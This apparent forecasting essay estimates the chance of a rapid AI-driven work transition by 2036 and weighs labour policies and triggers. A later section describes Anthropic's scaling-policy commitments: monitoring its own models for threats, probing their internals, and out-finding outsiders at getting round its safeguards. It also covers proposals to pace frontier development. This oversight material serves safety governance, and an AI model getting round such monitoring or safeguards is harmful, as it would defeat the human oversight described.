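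> chance of a yes = sum over the three periods of (chance that AI crosses the capability threshold in that period × chance that deployment then follows in time)

The dates matter because firms would have about eight years to reorganise if a system arrives in 2028, but hardly any time if it arrives in 2035.

### Three sets of inputs

The figures below are illustrations. No survey or model produced them.

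| View | | By 2029 | 2030–2033 | 2034–2036 | Later or never | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Arrival | 40% | 25% | 10% | 25% | |
| | Deployment follows | 50% | 30% | 5% | – | **28%** |
| Sceptical | Arrival | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | |
| | Deployment follows | 25% | 10% | 2% | – | **5%** |
| Fast | Arrival | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% | |
| | Deployment follows | 80% | 50% | 10% | – | **64%** |

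In the middle view, the earliest period contributes 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 percentage points. The next contributes 7.5 points and the last only half a point. Doubling the deployment chance in the last period would therefore add only half a point, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent in the first would add four.

Published forecasts are a starting point for the arrival figures, once adjusted for the different events they cover. Much then depends on whether AI that excels at tidy tasks can also handle untidy ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts this among the four biggest unresolved questions in the field. Attempts to measure it are still rather odd, such as a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Someone who puts 50 percent on "later or never" probably expects AI to remain worse at untidy tasks than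 at tidy ones.

To estimate the deployment chances, it helps to know how fast adoption would have to be. Suppose that AI crosses the threshold in the middle of each period (mid-2028 for the first), and that at that point 5 percent of work already takes a third of the time it used to. The S-curve formula then gives the yearly growth rate needed for that share to reach half of all work by the end of 2036.

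| AI crosses the capability threshold | Years left | Yearly growth rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Start of 2032 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Mid-2035 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The use of AI at work has so far grown at a rate of 0.15 to 0.3. A deployment chance of 50 percent for the earliest period therefore means an even chance that adoption will grow somewhat faster than that once AI can do much more. The fast view's 50 percent for the next period is a stronger claim, because adoption would have to grow about twice as fast as the top of that range.

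The sceptical and fast views differ about as much over adoption as over AI capability. Replacing only the sceptic's deployment chances with the fast view's raises the sceptic's estimate from 5 to 20 percent, and replacing only the arrival dates raises it to 19 percent.

Someone who can't choose between the two views might average them, but the result depends on the method. Averaging the final answers gives about 34 percent, while averaging the inputs and then multiplying gives 27 percent. The higher figure is right if early AI and fast adoption tend to come together, for instance because better AI is easier to install, and the lower one is right if they are unrelated. Some connection seems likely, so the answer should probably fall between the two figures.

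### Ten steps to less than 1 percent

Estimates that multiply more factors are harder to check, because a small bias in each factor compounds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten factors in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
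|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| AI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Firms build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
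| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The running cost lowers the estimate most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the amount of computing a human brain might do, and estimated that matching it in 2023 would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost would have to fall at least 10,000-fold.

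Christiano objected that AI doesn't have to meet most of these conditions separately, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI could manage with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above its own average. That gives a chance of one in 32, when the right answer is one in two.

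Sanders replied that each probability already assumes success at the earlier steps. The war step, for example, gives the chance that no war delays AI past 2043. It allows for wars within those 20 years, and Sanders expected that most wouldn't cause such a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed out that the same ten steps give 41 percent by 2100, so the format doesn't always produce a tiny probability.

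That is a fair defence of the format, but it doesn't show that the ten numbers are high enough. Halving the chance of failure at every step raises the result thirtyfold, from 0.4 to 12 percent, though each adjustment would look modest on its own. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help if a step was never strictly necessary. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Sanders agreed with another reader that low running costs and growing chip production are strongly correlated, and later accepted that the estimated risk from a war over Taiwan might be too high.

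The steps also depend on one another because of timing. Sanders explained that the chances of derailment were high partly because this kind of AI, if it came at all, would probably come close to 2043, leaving little slack for delays. So anyone who raises the early probabilities should raise the later ones too.

### Whether long products always mislead

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that forecasts of this kind usually come out too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50 percent and arrived at about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four, the same method gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. A candidate who has survived four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and Yudkowsky thinks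 people struggle to anticipate how much they would learn from that. They also hesitate to give any stage more than 90 percent, so adding stages can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, questioned whether multiplying the probabilities of stages gives bad estimates. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's calculation of the chance that future doctors could revive people frozen after death as an especially bad example. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. The arithmetic is sound, and one failed forecast about Trump is weak evidence against the method. It can go wrong when forecasters include steps that aren't necessary, or barely raise the probability of later steps on the assumption that earlier ones succeeded.

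*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage* warns of the opposite error, listing many routes to an event and treating them as independent. Treated this way, five routes to a rapid transition with a 15 percent chance each would give a combined chance of 56 percent. If all five relied on the same breakthrough in robotics, the true figure might be little more than 15 percent.

### The ten steps in late 2026

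Events since 2023 suggest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too pessimistic about algorithms and learning, at least for office work. Models now finish week-long technical tasks and learn quickly where a computer can check the results. Sanders, like Narayanan, pointed to the slow training of self-driving cars, and that argument is still persuasive for hands-on work.

The evidence on running costs is mixed. Ord found that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and concluded that costs were rising at the frontier. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* uses METR's data and finds the opposite. AI's cost relative to a person's has not risen as tasks got longer, and time horizons still double about every three months when spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost. The test with a spending cap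 is more direct because it shows what AI can do at a fixed price relative to people.

In METR's NanoGPT experiment, which tested open-ended research, people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each one percent speed-up, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. AI agents were better value than people only up to a total spend of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. None of these systems can do a whole job unaided, so their prices aren't a full test of the $25 step. Still, even $120 an hour is about 1/2,000 of the low end of the brain-based estimate.

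Robotics gives much less reason to raise the estimate, because few robots can yet compete with people on cost. At its recent pace, the stock of AI chips grows 36-fold in three years, and no war, pandemic or depression has stopped that growth. But only a little over three of the 20 years have passed, so the derailment steps remain mostly untested.

If someone now gave algorithms 85 percent, learning 70 percent and running costs 60 percent, and left the other probabilities unchanged, the product would rise from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. That would still be the probability of AI doing nearly all work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which is far more than the working question requires. Sanders said the paper's probabilities would have been higher for an easier definition.

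Sanders and Christiano agreed that they probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. Christiano thought that automating research would bring the date much closer, while Sanders doubted that even four times the research labour would be path-breaking. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled supports Christiano's view, though a doubling falls well short of an explosion.

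### Double counting, wrong events and missing slowdowns

METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecast forward. Someone who raises their own estimate because of the report, and then again because that group raised theirs, counts the same measurements twice. Suppose the report was twice as likely to appear if AI will cross the capability threshold by 2029 as if it won't. The report would then raise a 40 percent estimate (odds of 2 to 3) to 57 percent (odds of 4 to 3). Doubling the odds again for the group's forecast would raise it to 73 percent. The forecast deserves extra weight only for evidence or reasoning that the report lacked.

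Another easy mistake is to borrow a forecast of a different event. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of how long it would take before AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs: four years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Cotra's median falls in 2036, but it concerns what AI could do, and only in remote jobs, so it doesn't imply a 50 percent chance of a yes. In the middle view, AI has a 75 percent chance of crossing the capability threshold by the end of 2036, but the chance of a yes is only 28 percent.

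Many capability forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. If the middle view's arrival figures rest on that assumption, they need a correction. Suppose a deliberate slowdown has a 20 percent chance, about what the Swift Centre panel gave, and would push half of each period's probability into the next. A slowdown would then change the arrival figures to 20, 32.5, 17.5 and 30 percent and lower the chance of a yes from 28 to 21 percent. Weighting the chances with and without a slowdown by 20 and 80 percent gives about 26.5 percent.

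The correction is small because much of the delayed AI would still arrive by 2033. It would be larger if the slowdown lasted many years, or if governments also stopped firms from using existing AI. A forecaster who has already lowered the deployment chances for that reason shouldn't subtract it again.

### Updating on one new measurement

Suppose METR repeats its assessment in 2027 and finds that AI progress has reached three times its old pace, with computing still growing at the usual rate. The forecaster needs to judge, ideally before the result is known, how likely that finding would be for each arrival period. The forecaster then multiplies each starting probability by that likelihood and divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent. The likelihoods here are again invented.

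| AI crosses the capability threshold | Before | Likelihood of the finding | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 40% | 50% | 20.0% | 60% |
| 2030–2033 | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 23% |
| 2034–2036 | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Later or never | 25% | 15% | 3.75% | 11% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **33.25%** | **100%** |

With the deployment chances unchanged, the chance of a yes rises from 28 to 37 percent. If METR measures a slower pace, the same method lowers it to 23 percent. The total in the table implies that the forecaster gave the faster pace a probability of about 33 percent. Weighting the two revised estimates by 33 and 67 percent gives 28 percent again, as it should. A forecaster who expects the next measurement to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

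News about adoption can matter as much. Suppose instead that the share of work hours AI saves doubles within a year, from 2.1 to 4.2 percent. That is a growth rate of about 0.7, twice the rate required for the earliest arrival period. If the forecaster responded by raising the first two deployment chances from 50 and 30 percent to 65 and 40 percent, the chance of a yes would also rise to about 37 percent.

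A dated record of each change to an estimate makes mistakes easier to undo. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* includes such a record from one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, whose median for top-expert-dominating AI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Each change is listed with a reason. The July change came from corrections to the group's model and from evidence that AI was slowing programmers down, presumably METR's first trial. Newer evidence has since superseded that trial. A forecaster who had halved their odds of early arrival because of it could look up the entry, double the odds again, and then judge the newer evidence separately.

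## Planning for fast and slow outcomes

A government deciding whether to expand its nursing colleges needs to know whether a rapid transition is likely enough to justify spending the money now, but not whether the chance is 26 or 28 percent. For many actions, the right decision is the same across a wide range of estimates.

Some actions are worth taking however fast AI progresses. Clear rules on who pays when an AI books the wrong operation would help hospitals that already use AI, and regular records of how long ordinary work takes would be useful even if AI progress stopped. Starting to retrain office workers as nurses on a large scale early makes sense only if a transition is likely enough, because much of the money would be wasted if the office jobs survived. Emergency payments to people who lose their jobs can wait for a trigger, which is a measurement agreed in advance that sets off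 a planned action, provided the payment system is working by then.

Planners also need a probability for the outcome that would hurt them. A labour ministry cares about how much ordinary work gets faster. An agency worried about losing control of AI cares more about the pace of AI research, which could speed up sharply while most jobs stay the same.

### When early preparation pays

Suppose a rapid transition would cost a country $20 billion through unemployment and failed firms. Preparing now would cost $1 billion and reduce that loss by 30 percent, or $6 billion. The country pays the $1 billion whether or not the transition comes, so preparing is better than doing nothing only if the chance of a transition is above one in six.

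The country could also wait for a trigger. Acting later costs $2 billion because everyone is in a hurry, and it cuts the loss by only 15 percent, or $3 billion. But if the trigger is reliable, the country spends nothing unless a transition is really coming. In billions of dollars, the expected gains over doing nothing are:

> preparing now = 6p − 1
>
> waiting for the trigger = 3p − 2p = p

The two are equal at 20 percent. Above that, the country should prepare now, and below it, it should wait. The three illustrative estimates of the working question give these results:

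| View | Chance | Gain from preparing now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5% | −$0.70 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Middle | 28% | $0.68 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Fast | 64% | $2.84 billion | $0.64 billion |

The middle and fast views lead to the same decision, even though their estimates of the chance differ by more than a factor of two. Refining the estimate is worthwhile mainly when it could move the chance across 20 percent.

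Cheap groundwork can also change the decision. Suppose the country spends $0.1 billion now on drafting the law and testing the payment system, and can then cut the loss by 25 percent instead of 15 percent when the trigger fires. The expected gain is $(3*p* − 0.1) billion. Laying the groundwork beats plain waiting if *p* is above 5 percent and beats full preparation if *p* is below 30 percent. A planner with the middle view should therefore lay the groundwork and wait, for an expected gain of $0.74 billion.

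### When the trigger comes late

Real triggers are less reliable than the one in the example. If the trigger fires so late that acting cuts the loss by only 10 percent, the country spends $2 billion to save $2 billion, and waiting for the trigger is no better than doing nothing. Preparing now is then the best choice if the chance of a fast transition is above 17 percent. If the trigger fires even later, the country would do better to ignore it.

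False alarms also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose the trigger always fires in time for a real transition, but also fires one time in ten when none is coming, and the country spends the $2 billion each time. Waiting is then not the best choice at any probability of a transition. The country should prepare now if that probability is above 17 percent and do nothing if it is lower.

A trigger also has to leave time for the response. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI's share of all work nearly doubles during 2029. If a government waited for layoffs that year before opening a two-year retraining programme, it would have no graduates until 2031. To have graduates in 2029, it would have to start the programme in 2027, when the three scenarios still look much the same. Unemployment is therefore a poor trigger for retraining, though it could work for cash payments.

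Passing a law also takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Governments can avoid some of this delay by passing the law in advance and writing the trigger into it.

### How governments can use scenarios

Testing a plan against several scenarios shows where it would fail. For example, a department can use the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* to check how its plans would fare if AI became very capable but few firms used it. A plan that works only if capability and adoption rise together needs a fallback.

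Economists' forecasts can put numbers on such a test. Karger and colleagues asked economists what 2030 would look like under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their median answers were:

| In 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 | 9% | 10% | 11% |
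| Median household income | $83,000 | $85,000 | $87,000 |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

The first four rows differ little between slow and rapid progress, but AI's electricity use and the use of AI at work are roughly three times as high under rapid progress. A grid operator therefore needs to know soon which scenario is coming, because power lines take years to build. For a finance ministry, the scenario matters less in the short run than ordinary uncertainty about growth. In economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario, growth has a one-in-ten chance of being below 1.2 percent and the same chance of being above 5.5 percent. Karger and colleagues calculate that differences between scenarios account for only about 5 percent of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts.

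These forecasts would be a poor guide if AI followed the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15 percent. A careful ministry would also test its budget against that case, but would not spend the extra revenue in advance.

Budget planners can test longer-term plans against forecasts from different institutions. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in countries with high exposure to it, which compounds to between 4 and 14 percent over ten years. They also cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection of a gain of only 1.5 percent by 2035. If a pension system stays solvent only with the OECD's upper figure, the government is relying on AI, even if it doesn't intend to.

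### Policies for displaced workers

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies, each considered on its own. The table covers five of them. Participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| Policy | Median effect economists expected by 2030 | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining credits of up to $25,000 a year for two years | Growth up 0.1 points, participation up 0.5 points | 72% |
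| Unemployment benefits of 75% of old pay for up to 18 months, plus wage insurance | None on growth or participation | 62% |
| "Manhattan Project for AI", with federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year | Biggest rise in growth of the six | 56% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | No effect on growth, much lower participation | 37% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | Biggest rise in participation of the six | 14% |

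The sixth policy was a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, with the revenue going to consumers. The general public supported the broader measures far more than economists did. Among the public, 57 percent supported the job guarantee and 48 percent the basic income.

The retraining forecast assumes no particular AI scenario. Raising labour force participation by half a percentage point would add well over a million people, a good result for a modest programme. But if progress is rapid, economists expect AI to reduce the number of jobs by around 10 million by 2050, and several doubted that workforce programmes could keep up. Retraining also depends on knowing which jobs will last. A two-year course is riskier when AI's abilities change every few months, unless it leads to hands-on work such as nursing, where robots can do little so far.

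The case for better unemployment insurance is strong even though economists expected it to do nothing for growth or labour force participation, because its purpose is to stop a layoff from ruining a household, which neither measure captures. There is also some evidence that such help pays for itself. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, which found that it shortened unemployment by almost four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 and cost the government nothing overall. Those workers were looking for jobs in an otherwise normal economy, so the result may not carry over to a period when AI displaces millions at once, but it does make wage insurance a sensible choice if the transition is slow.

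How a government funds these programmes could matter as much as their design. In the survey, payroll taxes would pay for both the retraining and the unemployment insurance. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third while total pay hardly changes, so a payroll tax would raise little extra money as claims surged. Revenue from a tax on capital income or consumption would grow with the economy. A government could agree now to switch to such a tax if labour's share of income fell below a set level.

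AI companies have also proposed policies. Anthropic's include capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance could start now, but a much larger safety net is better suited to a trigger, because it would be expensive and hard to reverse if AI displaced few people. Economists in the survey gave each of its six policies at most a 15 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

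### What Anthropic does when AI doubles its pace

The best-known trigger for AI developers appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It concerns the automation of research, and Anthropic can cross it in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
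- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic clarified in July that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

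On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based the investor statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic hasn't published its forecast, so outsiders can't check it.

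It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is done. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The announcement may also have come almost four months late, since METR thinks the July models could already have crossed the threshold.

Crossing it commits Anthropic to more security and scrutiny, but not to a pause. The company plans to:

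- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including from its own staff and models
- test its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
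- publish its findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two narrow cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a model beyond the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument and Anthropic can't. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first case will seldom arise. The second doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model can't make the argument.

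The policy used to be stricter. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training if its models reached certain capabilities before it could be sure they were safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals work better.

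Anthropic's concern about competition is reasonable, since a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But planners outside the company shouldn't count on a voluntary trigger to slow anything down, because the company can rewrite the trigger when it is close to being met. Anthropic has revised the definition of this one twice since February.

### The employees' letter and the option to slow down

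On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, because society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight (Reece, 2026).

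Like the $0.1 billion example, this is groundwork that costs little now and makes a later response more effective. Mowshowitz argues much the same in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that without preparation companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

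Government help matters because the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows alone loses customers and staff while the danger stays about the same. A rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage, but an American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the same dilemma would remain between countries.

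People who consider the danger immediate object to the word "option". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so that the United States has time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If Lifland is right about the danger, the conditions for using the tools have already been met before the tools are built. The tools would still be necessary, because nobody can enforce a pause without a way to check what companies are doing with their chips.

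### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation. Its most novel element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Testers would have that time to find problems before the model influenced its successors.

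Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

The effects on AI progress look small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration. The estimated effect of the six-week training delay is only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is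 slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their similar results are not independent of Lifland's.

The delay is modest because researchers keep working during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay can still be longer than a single wait, because each generation arrives a little later and then has its own wait.

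Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the ratio of delay to wait falls from 2.6 for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait.

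In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after research takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks, even if each delayed progress by its full length. Lifland views the offer more favorably because it gives companies practice with a method that a regulator could later extend.

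The rule would also need a definition of "significantly greater" capabilities. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. If small improvements were exempt, a company could release many of them in a row and hardly wait.

Lifland's deeper objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei's September plan included coordination with China, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A waiting period can't settle their disagreement about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. A longer wait is still a reasonable first step on either view, since an agency could extend it if testing went badly.

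These proposals change little for someone planning for jobs, because a delay of a few months in capability would barely affect how much work AI speeds up by the end of 2036. A pause of several years would affect it a great deal.

### Four triggers to watch

Reaching a trigger level should change a decision. The planner with the middle view started with an estimate of 28 percent, where groundwork was the best choice. A finding that AI progress had reached three times its old pace raised that estimate to 37 percent, above the 30 percent at which full preparation becomes worthwhile.

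| What to watch | Source | How often | Delay | Level that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research pace | Anthropic's risk reports and outside reviews of them | Every three to six months | Up to 30 days, plus the time before faster research shows in models | Three times the old pace, with computing growing as usual |
| Task speed-ups | METR's trials and surveys | No fixed schedule | Several months | Three times as fast on ordinary office work, including checking |
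| Adoption | Harvard University's tracker | About every quarter | Up to about three months | AI use in 8% of work hours by August 2027, or 13% by August 2028 |
| Growth | Official American figures for output per hour | Every quarter | Just over a month, with later revisions | A rise of 4% over four quarters |

The pace of AI research gives the earliest warning, but measuring it depends on what one company chooses to disclose. It is a good trigger for extending a waiting period or tightening security, but a weak one for spending on jobs, because the effects of faster research may not reach ordinary workplaces for years.

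The adoption levels come from the economists' scenarios. Getting from 5.3 percent of work hours in August 2026 to the economists' 24 percent by early 2030 takes an S-curve growth rate of about 0.5 a year, compared with 0.28 for the moderate scenario and 0.13 for the slow one. The three paths would look like this:

| AI use as a share of work hours | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 6.0% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
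| August 2028 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 13.1% |

These figures are approximate, partly because the economists started from a lower estimate for 2024 than the tracker's. In 2027 the gap between the moderate and rapid paths is only 1.5 points, not much more than the one-point fall between May and August 2026. A planner should therefore act only after two high readings in a row, or wait until 2028, when the gap is over four points. Hours saved are worth checking at the same time.

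Growth is the slowest signal. A narrow yes to the working question would raise output per hour by about 4 percent each year, but a recovery from a recession could also cause a rise of that size. Growth data therefore works best as confirmation, for example before a government makes permanent changes to its tax system.

The data on task speed-ups have the weakest source, because METR mostly studies technical workers. A statistics agency could collect better data by timing the same few thousand tasks each year, from preparing tax returns to writing handover notes. That would cost far less than any of the six policies and would give planners a direct measure of whether work was getting faster.
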